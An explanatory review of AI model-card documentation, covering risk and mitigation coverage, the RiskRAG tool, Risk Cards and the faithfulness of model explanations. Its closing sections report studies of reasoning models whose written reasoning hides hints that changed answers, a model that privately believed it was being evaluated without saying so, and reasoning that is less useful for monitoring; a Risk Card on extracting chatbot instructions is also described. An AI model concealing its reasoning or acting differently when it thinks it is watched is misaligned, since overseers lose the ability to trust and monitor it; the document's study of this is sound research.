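The estimates differ mostly because they cover different sets of model cards and use different definitions of documentation. A loose keyword search finds matches in 75 percent of popular models' cards, while reading popular cards finds limitations in about 40 percent. When the search covers all cards, the figure falls to between 14 and 17 percent, or 2 percent after excluding blank forms. Almost no cards have a section explicitly labeled as ethics.

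### Whether popularity predicts better documentation

Liang and colleagues concluded that the most downloaded models have more thorough cards. But Chae and colleagues found almost no relationship between downloads and the number of safety-related keywords among their 500 models, with downloads accounting for less than 1 percent of the variation.

Part of this disagreement comes from the range of models each study covered. Every model in Chae's sample is popular by the standards of a platform where most of the millions of models are hardly ever downloaded. Comparisons across the full range of popularity show large differences in documentation. Yang (2024), in *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, found that, among 7,433 dataset cards, 86.0 percent of the 100 most downloaded had all the suggested sections filled in, compared with 7.9 percent of those with no downloads. For model cards,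 *Learning From the Best* (2026) cites a study that graded documentation from 0 to 5, in which the 1,000 most downloaded models scored higher than the bottom 1,000.

This can't be the whole explanation, because the difference Liang found appears within the 1,000 most downloaded models. In that group, 221 cards (22.1 percent) had a limitations section. The top 100 models accounted for 39 of these, so the rate for the other 900 was about 20 percent, hardly more than the 17.4 percent for all cards. Nearly all the advantage in 2022 therefore belonged to the top 100. Many of those models seem to have come from academic research, since 67 percent of their cards had a citation section.

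The way Chae measures safety documentation is another likely reason. The keyword counts include so many ordinary words that they would make any real relationship between downloads and safety documentation harder to detect.

Chae and colleagues found that the developer mattered more. Cards from Meta and Google contained many of the keywords, while cards for Alibaba's Qwen models contained few. Qwen made up 19.2 percent of the sample, so one company's habits could easily offset any advantage that popular models otherwise had. Mehraj and colleagues found a similar pattern by platform. Nvidia's cards covered privacy, safety and risk in some detail, while those on Kaggle, where anyone can upload a model, mostly gave only a description and instructions for use.

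Among well-known models, the developer is therefore a better guide than the number of downloads to whether a model card documents ethical issues and risks. Popularity is useful mainly for comparing well-known models with the many obscure ones.

### Hobby projects and the averages

The 2 percent figure includes many models that few people, if any, use. Hugging Face is full of experiments, student exercises and slightly altered copies, whose makers can hardly be expected to write a risk assessment. Chakraborti and colleagues found that individuals had uploaded 87.57 percent of the usable models, and that people had built applications on the platform with only 5.46 percent of them. In Liang's data, models with cards drew 90.5 percent of all downloads, although they were a minority of the repositories.

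So a typical download is much more likely to come with a card than a typical model is. But the 90.5 percent includes cards that don't mention risk. Even among the 100 most downloaded models, where the objection should be strongest, 61 percent had no limitations section in 2022. In Mehraj's sample of popular cards from 2025, 52 of 90 had none.

Erfan and colleagues excluded little-used models by setting a threshold of 100 downloads, which removed about 97 percent of the models on the platform. Documentation of limitations was still weak or missing among those that remained. The most useful figure would be the share of downloads that come with substantive risk documentation, but nobody has published it. That share must be well above 2 percent, but it is probably below half if heavily used models resemble the popular ones whose cards researchers have read.

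A model with few downloads could still do harm, because a single clinic or employer could use it to make decisions about many people. Chakraborti and colleagues looked for a difference in how often developers of models for medicine or finance write about risks compared with other developers, and found none.

### Which developers write about risks

That finding comes from two regressions that Chakraborti and colleagues ran to find out what distinguishes the few models with risk documentation. The first covers 7,092 models (the abstract says 7,902, apparently with two digits swapped). It includes only models with a known size and publicly released training data, so the sample represents the most open models on the platform. Even among these, only 7.86 percent had risk documentation, and 23.19 percent reported an evaluation.

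The regression estimates how each factor changes the odds of risk documentation, holding the others constant. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. Models with a reported evaluation had 149.2 percent higher odds of having documented risks. Chakraborti and colleagues describe such models as "149.2% more likely" to have them, which slightly overstates the effect. If a model without a reported evaluation had a 5 percent chance of having documented risks, a similar model with one would have a chance of about 11.6 percent.

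Models whose developers reported carbon emissions had almost nine times the odds of documenting risks, presumably because a conscientious developer does both. Larger teams, larger training datasets and more frequent updates also went with more risk documentation. Audio models had less of it, and so did models from developers who had uploaded many others. (The table of results seems to show the opposite for updates and for prolific developers, but only because the researchers used reciprocals of those two variables.)

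Models with more likes were somewhat more likely to document risks, but this result disappeared in a simpler version of the regression. The number of applications built on a model made no difference, and companies were no more or less likely than individuals to document risks. Medical models appeared less likely to do so, but the difference did not meet the researchers' threshold for statistical significance.

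The second regression covers 789 of these models that had competed on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which Hugging Face ran from May 2023 to June 2024. The leaderboard publicly ranked language models by their average accuracy on six tests, which included school science questions, common sense and arithmetic problems. All 789 had therefore been through some evaluation, and 8.7 percent documented risks, a little more than in the larger sample.

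Developers documented risks less often for more accurate models. Each standard deviation of extra accuracy was associated with 53.4 percent lower odds of documentation, which would reduce the average 8.7 percent chance to about 4 percent. Larger models, larger teams, frequent updates and carbon reporting were again associated with more documentation, and prolific developers again documented less. Companies had about 81 percent lower odds of documenting risks than individuals.

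Chakraborti and colleagues blame competition. They argue that developers who test a model to understand it will find its faults and may write them down, whereas a ranking by accuracy rewards only a higher score. This explanation is plausible and would reconcile the two results, but the regression can't rule out others. For example, some high-scoring models may have been small modifications of another team's model, and their developers may have thought that the original card covered the risks.

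The second result is also much less secure than the first. Only about 69 of the 789 models had documented risks, and the regression uses them to estimate the effects of 24 factors. Statisticians usually want around ten cases for each factor. The estimate for companies is especially doubtful, since the larger sample showed no clear difference. The link between evaluation and risk documentation deserves more confidence because it is based on about 560 documented models, but it doesn't prove that making developers evaluate their models would lead them to document risks.

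Chakraborti and colleagues did not judge whether the risk documentation was adequate for the model, so one vague sentence counts as much as a careful assessment, unless the sentence came from a template.

### Which risks the cards mention

Liang and colleagues used software to group the sentences in limitations sections by topic. About 30 percent of the sections mentioned limits of the data, such as unfiltered text from the internet, and 27 percent mentioned limits of the model, such as a maximum input length. Almost 12 percent contained a disclaimer, such as a warning against using the model as a clinical diagnostic tool. These shares add up to about 69 percent, so at least 31 percent of the sections covered none of these topics, or none that the software detected.

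Among the 100 most downloaded models, sections on limitations mentioned data and model limits nearly twice as often. The biggest difference was in disclaimers, which appeared in 89.2 percent of them. Some disclaimers are useful, such as a warning against medical use, but others mainly protect the developer. Liang and colleagues quote one that assigns third parties responsibility for reducing the risks of their own use. The apparent advantage of popular models may therefore partly reflect legal caution.

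For the *Catalog*, Rao and colleagues used a language model to extract every risk that developers mentioned, then removed duplicates with software and by hand, reducing 37,401 mentions to 2,863 distinct risks. Most were technical, such as the limits of a model's abilities, unsafe output and bias. The team compared these with 869 cases in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and found that malicious use and misinformation made up the largest share of the cases but a much smaller share of the risks developers mentioned.

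The comparison is somewhat unfair to developers. The database relies on media reports, which probably favor fraud and fake images over less visible harms, such as a hiring tool that ranks some applicants too low. Rao and colleagues also concede that misuse depends on unpredictable human behavior. But the original model card proposal included a question for developers about which known uses were especially fraught, and by 2024 fraud and manipulation with AI were common enough that developers did not have to predict them.

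## What model cards say about reducing risks

When developers warn that a model could help fraudsters, the people who build products on it still need to know what to do about it. A mitigation statement is a passage in which developers explain what they did, or what the user should do, to reduce a named risk. A complete one has five parts:

- the risk, meaning what could go wrong, in which use and for whom;
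- the measure that reduces it, such as a filter or a change to the training data;
- the person or company that has to apply the measure;
- the evidence that the measure works;
- the risk that remains once somebody has applied it.

*Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* (Derczynski, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) separates hazards from risks. Bleach is a hazard because it could burn someone, and the risk depends on how likely that is and how bad the burn would be. By this standard, a developer who writes that a model may produce false information has named only a hazard. The risk may be high if people ask the model about politics and low if they use it to write fiction, and the sensible way to reduce it differs too.

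Measures also differ in who has to apply them. If developers remove violent images from the training data, everyone who downloads the model benefits, but a filter around the model protects people only in products whose builders install it.

### How many developers describe a measure

Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2024) give the fullest count in *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models*. They started with 2,347 documents. Of these, 1,869 were cards for models among the 2,000 most downloaded on Hugging Face in December 2023, and the rest were model cards and README files from GitHub. They searched for words related to ethics, removed false matches by hand, and kept one document from each group with nearly identical ethical text. This left 265 documents, which they sorted into six themes.

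| Theme | Share of the 265 documents |
|---|---|
| Risks in the model's behavior, such as biased output | 49% |
| Permitted and forbidden uses | 49% |
| Risk mitigation | 43% |
| Other, including disclaimers and environmental impact | 39% |
| References to other material | 32% |
| Problems with the data | 28% |

In 17 percent of the documents, developers described a step they took while building the model, mostly cleaning the data or carefully choosing its sources and annotators. Another 5 percent covered the period after development. Some of those developers reported a safety evaluation, but others only admitted that they had not followed up on the risks, so the 43 percent slightly overstates how many described a measure.

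The most common kind of mitigation was advice to downstream developers, who build on models that others have trained. It appeared in 75 documents (28 percent), which contained 108 pieces of advice in total. About 30 percent of this advice was to assess the risks of one's own application, and 15 percent was to fine-tune the model, or train it further for a particular use. A third was even more generic, such as to learn about the risks, tell end users about them or take "appropriate" measures. Only 22 percent included a technique for screening the model's inputs or outputs.

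Gao and colleagues also judged the advice document by document. They found an "actionable direction" in 26 of the 265 documents, or about one in ten. Those 26 were 34.7 percent of the documents that gave any advice.

Developers were often just as vague about the risks themselves. Of the documents that discussed risks in the model's behavior, about 75 percent mentioned them only briefly, 18.5 percent gave an example and 6.2 percent reported a test result. One of the better cards, for a model that detects toxic comments, has a table of the model's performance for different ethnic groups, genders and disabilities. A programmer who adds a filter to that model can use the table as a baseline to measure whether the gaps shrink, but a warning that the output may be biased provides no such baseline.

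These figures describe models that were popular three years ago. In a smaller, more recent study, Puhlfürß and colleagues examined ten model cards, including five for trending models, which gave users no recommendations for reducing risks. Only cards that earlier studies had praised gave any, and these again advised users to assess the risks further or fine-tune the model.

### From ethical documents to all popular cards

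Gao's 43 percent applies only to documents that discuss ethics, and most popular cards do not. Of the 1,869 Hugging Face cards, 656 contained at least one of the keywords. The researchers read a random 243 of these and found that 88, or 36 percent, had nothing to do with ethics. Many had matched on "private," as in a private dataset, or "disclaimer," which Hugging Face's staff use when they write a card for a developer. If the same share of all 656 were false matches, about 418 cards discussed ethics, or 22 percent of the 1,869. The keywords probably missed few others, since the researchers found no ethical discussion in 50 cards without a match.

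Mitigation appeared in 48 percent of the distinct texts that Gao and colleagues analyzed from Hugging Face model cards. The roughly 418 cards contained only 186 distinct texts, so each text appeared in more than two cards on average, and the paper does not report which ones developers copied most. The share of popular cards that mention mitigation therefore can't be calculated as 48 percent of 22 percent, or about 11 percent.

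Between about 5 and 17 percent of popular cards covered mitigation. Ninety of the 186 texts included it, but some texts appeared in more than one card. The share is about 5 percent if all the copying involved the other 96 texts, and about 17 percent if it all involved the 90. Neither extreme is likely, but even the higher one means that more than four in five popular cards had nothing on how to reduce an ethical risk.

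### Three statements from real cards

Gao and colleagues quote several mitigation statements, and three of them show how much can be missing even when a developer has written something.

*Stable Beluga 7B* is Stability AI's card for a chat model it made by fine-tuning Meta's Llama 2. The card includes a sentence that Gao and colleagues quote from the card for a larger version. Stability AI warns of inaccurate, biased or objectionable answers and tells developers to perform "safety testing and tuning tailored to their specific applications." It doesn't specify any tests or the standard for passing them.

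The same card's sample code includes something close to a risk-reduction measure, an instruction reminding the model to be safe and do nothing illegal. Stability AI gives no evidence that this reminder helps. A programmer who replaces the sample instructions will remove it without knowing whether it had any effect.

The second statement is about CTRL, a language model from Salesforce. The company had considered misuse, and its post announcing the model, *Introducing a Conditional Transformer Language Model for Controllable Generation*, describes a careful review with advice from the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit. Gao and colleagues quote a passage in which Salesforce wrote that it would add a check to the CTRL interface to block "certain negative inputs."

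Gao and colleagues use this passage as their example of an actionable direction for downstream developers, which seems generous. It is a promise about Salesforce's own interface, so it does not protect anyone who downloads the model and runs it elsewhere. A programmer who wanted to copy the check would have to guess which inputs to block. If this counts as actionable, the 34.7 percent figure is based on a lenient standard.

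Later advice about CTRL was vaguer. An ethics section added to its Hugging Face card recommended that users evaluate accuracy, safety and fairness themselves, comply with the law and consult two acceptable use policies.

The third statement is in Suno's model card for Bark, which turns text into realistic speech. Suno concedes that people could use Bark for "nefarious purposes," although cloning a known person's voice is not straightforward. To reduce the chance of unintended use, the company also released a classifier that detects Bark's audio "with high accuracy."

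| Part | Stable Beluga | CTRL | Bark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | Inaccurate, biased or objectionable answers | Unspecified harmful output | Voice cloning and other misuse |
| Measure | Unspecified testing and tuning | A check that blocks some inputs | A classifier that detects Bark's audio |
| Who applies it | Downstream developers | Salesforce | Not stated |
| Evidence | None | None | "High accuracy," without a figure |
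| Remaining risk | Answers stay unpredictable | Not stated | Errors of the classifier not stated |

Bark's statement is the best of the three because anyone can download the classifier it describes. But a classifier can only identify fake speech after somebody has made it, and a person who gets a phone call in a relative's cloned voice will not run one. It would be more useful to a social network or a bank. Suno could have said so and given the classifier's error rate.

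Salesforce's *A Language Detector for Identifying Machine Generated Text* reports accuracy between 80.70 and 99.86 percent on text from fine-tuned versions of the generators, and warns that the results may not carry over to other language models. At the lowest accuracy, the detector misclassifies almost one text in five, so a teacher who knows this has reason not to accuse a student based on its result alone.

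### Rewriting a weak statement

The most specific fact in Stability AI's ethics section is that testing had been only in English. A developer could build a usable statement on that fact. In the following version, all the numbers and the test file are invented:

> We ran our safety tests only in English, so Stable Beluga 7B may insult or mislead people who write to it in other languages. We recommend putting a language filter in front of the model if your product is open to the public. The filter we tried stopped 970 of 1,000 messages in other languages, and most of the messages it missed were short. It does not prevent harmful answers in English, which the model gave to 31 of the 1,000 prompts in our test file.

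A programmer could install that filter in an afternoon and use the test file to check the last claim. A company can also see from the statement that the filter turns away people who don't write in English. If the company finds this unacceptable, it has to test the model in their languages instead.

The rewritten version is about as long as Stability AI's whole ethics section, but writing it requires running the tests first. If Stability AI had no results to report, better wording alone would not have helped much.

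### Forbidding a use instead of making it safer

Developers can also try to reduce risk by telling people what not to do with a model. In Gao's sample, 27 percent of the documents listed out-of-scope uses and 21 percent warned against deliberate misuse. Some of these limits are clear enough to follow. For example, the developer of a model that predicts personality from a person's writing warned against using it for critical decisions about people in employment, education or legal matters.

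Other model cards only repeat the advice to assess risks. The card for Falcon 180B, a large language model, lists as out of scope any production use without adequate assessment of risks and mitigation. The developers did not explain what counts as adequate, so a company can't tell whether it has complied.

Forbidding a use also reduces risk only if people obey, and they may have no legal duty to. Chae and colleagues found that 61.4 percent of the 500 most downloaded open-weight models had permissive open-source licenses, which let anyone use a model for almost anything. They argue that a license like Apache 2.0 leaves no legal room for a separate list of forbidden uses and often overrides one. Even when a restriction is binding, the developer of a downloadable model usually cannot see who is breaking it.

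### RiskRAG

Gao and colleagues suggest that programmers who find no useful advice in a model's card look at the cards of similar models. RiskRAG, the tool Rao and colleagues built to draft risk reports, automates this search.

To decide what a good report needs, the researchers read earlier work and had 16 AI developers criticize successive drafts over five rounds. One participant complained that the model card he had reviewed did not "supply alternative solutions." The researchers concluded that a report should meet five requirements. It should cover different types of risk specific to the model, present them clearly, connect them to real-world uses, give actionable ways to reduce them, and put the most important risks first.

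RiskRAG compares a description of the new model with 649 cases in the AI Incident Database and with the 2,672 model cards that remained after Rao and colleagues discarded copied risk sections. It retrieves the ten closest matches from each collection. A language model, GPT-4o, then rewrites the risks in these sources as short phrases that begin with a verb, drops or adapts those that don't fit the new model, and matches the remaining risks to four likely uses. RiskRAG takes mitigation measures from the similar cards and attaches each one to the risks it might reduce. Finally, it gives priority to risks that affect more of the four uses or that have already caused harm.

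The incident database lists risks but no measures for reducing them, so RiskRAG's advice can only be as good as the advice in existing model cards. One of its suggestions is to "filter the outputs of the model for irrelevant or inappropriate suggestions." This is better than telling developers to take appropriate measures, but it leaves out which filter to use, how well the filter works and what would get past it. The suggestion also comes from a different model's card, so nobody has tested it on the new model.

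Rao and colleagues checked the accuracy of the risks RiskRAG produced, but not of the measures. They ran it on 215 popular models whose cards already listed risks. Using ten similar cards, RiskRAG found 75 percent of the risks that the developers had listed, but only 20 percent of the risks it produced matched any in the original card. Rao and colleagues argue that many of the extra ones were real risks that the developers had left out, and their own reading of ten cards supports this. But some were wrong. For example, RiskRAG listed a risk that one model might create misleading images, although that model can only describe images.

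#### The study with 50 developers

Rao and colleagues then tested the reports on readers. In the first study, 50 developers compared a RiskRAG report with the risk sections of an ordinary model card. They had to write an email that asked a manager to approve a model for a hiring chatbot and described the model's risks and how to reduce them.

Afterward, 74 percent of participants preferred the RiskRAG report to the ordinary model card. They rated it higher for offering clear ways to reduce risks (4.08 versus 3.08 on a five-point scale) and thought it covered a wider range of risks. Connecting risks to uses was one of the five requirements, but participants rated the two almost equally for relevance to the hiring task (4.27 and 4.04, a difference that was not statistically significant).

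All 50 participants were men living in the United States. One of the two ordinary cards belonged to another model in the Stable Beluga family. Rao and colleagues chose that card because its risk sections were relatively detailed. If those sections resembled the ethics section of the 7B card, the card was a weak baseline for the RiskRAG report.

#### The study with 115 participants

The second study had 38 developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals. Each chose between two models for captioning news photos or for transcribing speech into subtitles. They first chose from short descriptions, then read about a real incident, read a risk report, and could change their choice. Everyone did this once with RiskRAG reports and once with ordinary cards.

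Three of the researchers scored the participants' explanations. After reading RiskRAG reports, developers named significantly more risks and more ways to reduce them. Designers named significantly more risks, but not significantly more ways to reduce them. Media professionals' explanations improved too little to rule out chance.

Among developers, 58 percent preferred the RiskRAG report, as did 63 percent of designers and 70 percent of media professionals. The result for developers, 22 of 38 people, could easily be due to chance.

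Developers and media professionals also became less confident in their choices after reading about the risks, whether they used RiskRAG or the ordinary cards. The difference between the two drops was not statistically significant. Rao and colleagues take the drop with RiskRAG as a sign that it makes people more cautious, and several participants wrote that they would proceed carefully. But participants in both conditions also read about the incident, and that may explain much of the effect.

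#### Whether readers would use a model more safely

The preference for RiskRAG shows that many readers find its reports clearer and more helpful than ordinary model cards. Clarity matters because readers can't apply a measure if they stop reading before they reach it. But part of the appeal was visual. Several participants praised the heat map that summarized the risks, while some who preferred ordinary cards liked the fuller explanations in the text. Participants might therefore also have preferred a well-designed report that gave poor advice.

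The results for developers are better evidence than the preferences, since naming a measure is a step toward using it. But no participant built anything, so the studies did not test whether people would apply the measures or whether the measures worked. The second study also could not show whether RiskRAG leads people to the safer model, because Rao and colleagues chose pairs of models with similar strengths and risks so that neither would be the right answer.

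A more direct test would be to give two groups of developers the same model with different risk reports, have them build the same product, and count how often each group's product causes a given harm.

### Uses the developer does not know

Stability AI could defend its advice by saying that it can't know what people will do with a general-purpose model. One person may use it to write stories, and another to answer questions about medicines. Derczynski and colleagues give good reasons not to prescribe the same measure for both uses. Members of the Reddit forum Wall Street Bets happily use ableist terms for themselves, so a filter on such words would only get in their way. Automatic filters are also more likely to mislabel African American English as toxic, so they may silence some of its speakers even if they protect other users.

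Responsibility for assessing risks is also hard to assign. One company may release a model, another may fine-tune it, and a third may put it into a customer service app. Derczynski and colleagues conclude that they can't specify who should assess which version.

These are strong arguments against a universal list of measures, but developers should still cover uses that anyone could foresee. Derczynski and colleagues point out that people don't usually use a model for everything. A company that releases an English chat model can expect people to use it for customer service, and it can test a few measures for that use.

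*Learning From the Best* notes that the developers' model card for Stable Diffusion 1.4, an image generator, describes the model's intended use with a safety checker, a filter that screens the generated images. Even without knowing what each user would request, the developers could foresee that some would ask for pornography.

Derczynski and colleagues propose Risk Cards, which could help assess the risks of foreseeable uses. Each card documents one risk rather than one model. It records who could be harmed, what must happen for the harm to occur, and a sample prompt with the harmful output. To assess a translation app, for example, an assessor would pick the cards that apply to translation, try to trigger each risk, and record how many attempts succeeded.

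A Risk Card has no field for mitigation, as Rao and colleagues object, but readers can often infer a way to reduce the risk from the entry on what must happen before harm occurs. One sample card covers the theft of the hidden instructions that a company gives its chatbot. To do damage, an outsider has to extract the instructions, recognize them as genuine and act on them. A company can therefore reduce the risk by keeping anything secret out of the instructions.

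*LITMUS* (2026) describes software that takes a description of how an AI system is used, lists the relevant risks from an existing taxonomy, and retrieves research that supports or fails to support each one. A developer with little time could start from this list and test ways to reduce the risks with the strongest evidence.

A developer's results for a safety measure may not hold after someone else fine-tunes the model. Many models also learn partly from the output of other models, and Chae and colleagues note that buyers can't tell whether a model's refusals of dangerous requests come from its own developer or from one of those other models. They propose a safety card that would list the models that influenced a new one, the source of its safety training, and its test results. If the developer also publishes the tests, whoever fine-tunes the model can rerun them to see whether the safety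 measure still works.

A model's uses become known soon after its release. Gao and colleagues recommend that developers invite people who have built successful products on a model to add their solutions to its card. For example, a hospital that has found a reliable way to catch wrong doses in a model's answers could publish the method and its error rate on the card, where other hospitals will look.

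## Whether documentation records the reasoning behind decisions

A hospital that catches a wrong dose in a model's answer may want a case explanation, which covers why the model suggested that dose. It may also want the design rationale, which covers why the developers released a model that makes such mistakes.

Credit scoring shows how little the two overlap. Suppose a bank uses a neural network to predict who will repay, and refuses a woman a car loan. Rudin gives a typical case explanation for such a refusal: the applicant would have qualified if she had $1,000 less debt. The bank's design rationale might read as follows (the numbers are invented):

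> We refuse applicants whose predicted risk of default is above 8 percent, because beyond that point the interest no longer covers our expected losses. We left out postal codes, which would have improved the predictions slightly, because they closely track race. We chose a neural network over a points table because it caught 3 more defaults in every 1,000 loans.

The woman can act on the case explanation by paying off some debt, or by complaining if the bank has recorded her debts wrongly. The design rationale gives her nothing to correct, but a regulator could use it to ask whether three defaults in a thousand justify a model that nobody can interpret.

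### What a card can hold

Developers write a model card once for each model, but an explanation of a single loan decision depends on the applicant's data, so a bank cannot write it until that person applies. A bank with 200,000 applicants a year would need 200,000 explanations, and it could not publish them without revealing people's debts. Leaving out these explanations is therefore not a flaw in a model card.

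This argument does not apply to models that are simple enough to print in full. Rudin shows a five-line scoring system that adds or subtracts points for age and prior arrests to predict whether police will arrest someone within three years of release. A 45-year-old with no prior arrests scores −1, which means a risk of 11.9 percent, and a 20-year-old with no prior arrests scores 1, a risk of 50 percent. The 20-year-old can see that age accounts for the whole difference and can argue that this is unfair. If a developer printed those five lines in a model card, everyone the system scored could work out the explanation for their own case.

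For a black box, a card can at least list the factors the model uses, so that an applicant knows whether her postal code matters. It can also name the method used to explain individual decisions. Two common methods, LIME and SHAP, estimate how much each input contributed to a prediction. *The Allure of Simplicity* (Grote, 2023) gives a toy example of a patient with a high predicted risk of kidney failure, where LIME might attribute 25 percent of the prediction to advanced age, 20 percent to high blood pressure, 15 percent to high creatinine and smaller shares to other factors. Counterfactual explanations, like the one about $1,000 of debt, identify a small change to the input that would have changed the result.

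The most useful entry would be a test of whether the explanations are faithful, meaning that they match what the model computed. The bank could take 1,000 refusals, change the factor that each explanation ranks highest, and report how often the predicted risk moved as the explanation implied. This test fits on a model card because it covers the model as a whole.

### How many cards cover interpretability

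In the *AI Transparency Atlas* (December 2025), Mamirov and colleagues counted how many cards have anything of this kind. They sorted the contents of 100 Hugging Face cards into eleven categories and rated each as detailed, only mentioned, or absent.

| Category | Share of the 100 cards with any content |
|---|---|
| Model architecture, evaluation metrics, compute requirements | Over 90% each |
| Safety evaluation | About 65% |
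| Bias and fairness | About 60% |
| Out-of-scope uses | About 60% |
| Interpretability | Under 20% |

The gap between interpretability and the technical categories is so wide that moderate errors in the ratings would not close it. But the *Atlas* does not explain how the 100 cards were chosen or who rated them. It also does not define interpretability, so a card might count because it names an explanation tool, or only because it mentions that the model is a decision tree.

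The sample probably leans toward well-documented models. Over 90 percent of its cards covered evaluation metrics, whereas Chakraborti and colleagues found an evaluation for only about 16 percent of usable models on Hugging Face. The share of all Hugging Face cards that contain nothing on interpretability is therefore likely to be higher than 80 percent.

Mamirov and colleagues also built software that scores documentation automatically, and ran it on 50 models, including closed ones. For each item on a list, the software searches the web for model cards, technical reports and blog posts. Three language models then rate what it finds as detailed, mentioned or absent, and the software uses the majority rating. Scoring all 50 models cost less than $3. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic earned about 80 percent of the available points, while most providers earned less than 60 percent.

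The models lost the most points on deceptive behavior (148 of 200), hallucinations (124 of 200) and child safety (116 of 200). Each item is worth four points for each of the 50 models. Because the software reads everything a company has published, these losses suggest that the information is missing from all of the company's documentation, not just the model card. However, Mamirov and colleagues report no comparison with human raters, so some of the losses could come from failed web searches.

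The scoring list has no item for interpretability, although the same team had just found that model cards omit it more often than any other category. A company could get full marks without documenting how to get an explanation of an output. The paper also describes the list as having 23 items, but the published table has 36.

### Explanations that do not match the model

Even if more developers named an explanation method in their model cards, readers would still need to know whether to trust the explanations. Rudin argues that an explanation of a black box must be wrong in some cases, because one that matched the model perfectly would be equivalent to it, and a bank could use the explanation instead of the black box. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 percent of the time is wrong for one applicant in ten, and applicants can't tell whether theirs is wrong.

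Matching a model's outputs is also a weak test of an explanation, because an explanation can predict those outputs correctly from factors the model does not use. Rudin's example is the news organization ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS, the risk score used in US courts. ProPublica fitted a simple model to the scores, found that race helped predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a model that uses only those two factors could produce the same pattern. Rudin thinks it is entirely possible that COMPAS does not use race beyond those correlations. She would call such findings summaries of predictions, because "explanation" implies that they describe the model's calculation.

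Other explanations are too incomplete to be useful. Rudin shows two saliency maps for a neural network that classifies a photograph of a dog. One highlights the evidence for the label "Siberian husky" and the other the evidence for "transverse flute", and the maps look almost the same.

Mathematical results support part of her objection. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) cites proofs that, for most non-trivial models, generating explanations that are both interpretable and faithful to the model's predictions is computationally intractable. These proofs matter less in practice than they might appear to, because building the best interpretable model is also computationally hard. Rudin points out that the CORELS algorithm nevertheless solved that problem in under a minute for the Florida re-arrest data.

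Even a faithful explanation describes only the model. *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Cancer* warns that SHAP and LIME do not by themselves establish biological mechanisms or causes. For instance, a patient whose predicted risk depends heavily on creatinine can't conclude that lowering it would protect her kidneys.

### Written reasoning in language models

Reasoning models are language models that write out intermediate steps before answering, and a developer might present this text as the reason for the answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested whether the text accurately explains the answer in 12 open-weight reasoning models. Young ran 498 multiple-choice questions with and without hints, such as a professor's opinion or a note in the question's metadata, that pointed to a particular wrong answer. Whenever a hint changed the answer, he checked whether the reasoning text acknowledged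 the hint.

The reasoning text acknowledged the hint in 39.7 percent of cases for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash and 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with the other ten models in between. Training method and model family predicted the rate better than size did. In a keyword search, about 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts acknowledged the hint, compared with 28.6 percent of the final answers. Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgment, but final answers may omit it simply because they are usually shorter. Either way, someone who sees only the answer learns much less about what influenced it.

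All of these percentages depend on what a researcher counts as an acknowledgment. A companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026), applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. A search for set phrases found acknowledgments in 74.4 percent of them. Adding a panel of three language models to judge the cases that the search had missed raised the rate to 82.6 percent. In the third method, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the text treated the hint as a reason for the answer rather than just mentioning it, which gave a rate of 69.7 percent.

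The methods' results differed most on hints that appealed to somebody's opinion. The phrase search with the panel counted 97.3 percent of those cases as faithful, while Claude Sonnet 4 counted 53.9 percent. Nearly all the difference came from texts that mentioned the opinion without presenting it as a reason. A bank's letter could do the same by listing a woman's debts among the facts of her application and then giving her short employment history as the reason for refusing it.

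The choice of method also changed the ranking of the models. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first with the panel, at 98.9 percent, and seventh with Claude Sonnet 4, at 68.3 percent. Its developer could truthfully put either number in a model card, so readers can interpret the number only if the card also describes the hints and the judging method. Full openness doesn't guarantee a high rate. The 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, whose data and code are public, reached 56.9 percent by the stricter standard.

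Reasoning models are still an improvement on models that don't write out their steps. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that their text mentions influential cues significantly more often. But even a perfect score on such a test would show only that the text included one factor a researcher had planted, not that the rest of the text matched what the model computed.

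The newest models may be harder to understand from their written reasoning. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. It also reports that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

### Reading the network directly

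Researchers can avoid relying on a model's written reasoning by examining the network itself. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand neural networks' mechanisms in full by breaking them into parts and working out how the parts interact. This has proven difficult, and Lindsey writes that over the past year the team has shifted toward work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

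*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer technique for translating a language model's internal activity into English. It starts with two copies of the model, one that turns a list of internal numbers into a description and one that tries to rebuild the numbers from that description alone. Training rewards both copies when the rebuilt numbers are close to the originals, which is possible only if the description carries information about them.

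The team used this technique to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and reported cases in which Claude "believed, but did not say, that it was being evaluated." However, the training does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions, so a description may read well and still be wrong. The researchers therefore checked their findings with independent methods, and a company that offered such descriptions to customers would have to do the same.

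Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, is more optimistic about the original goal. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Earlier work had found neurons that seemed to do several unrelated jobs, such as one that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata attributes most of this to weak tools and to fixable faults in the design of one early image model. He calls his view a working hypothesis. Even if it is right, a bank would need more than a list of what each neuron responds to in order to explain a single refusal.

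### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin wants developers to avoid black boxes for high-stakes decisions and use models that people can read, because explanations of black boxes are unreliable. She argues that with structured data, such as ages, debts and prior arrests, readable models are often about as accurate as black boxes, though critics usually say they are less accurate. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's power grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 percent on a fixed set of data. Being able to interpret the results improved the predictions more, because it exposed data errors and false assumptions that could then be corrected.

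She proposes that nobody should deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. Sellers would have to look for an interpretable model before offering a black box. She accepts that the rule could reduce industry participation if lawmakers applied it too broadly.

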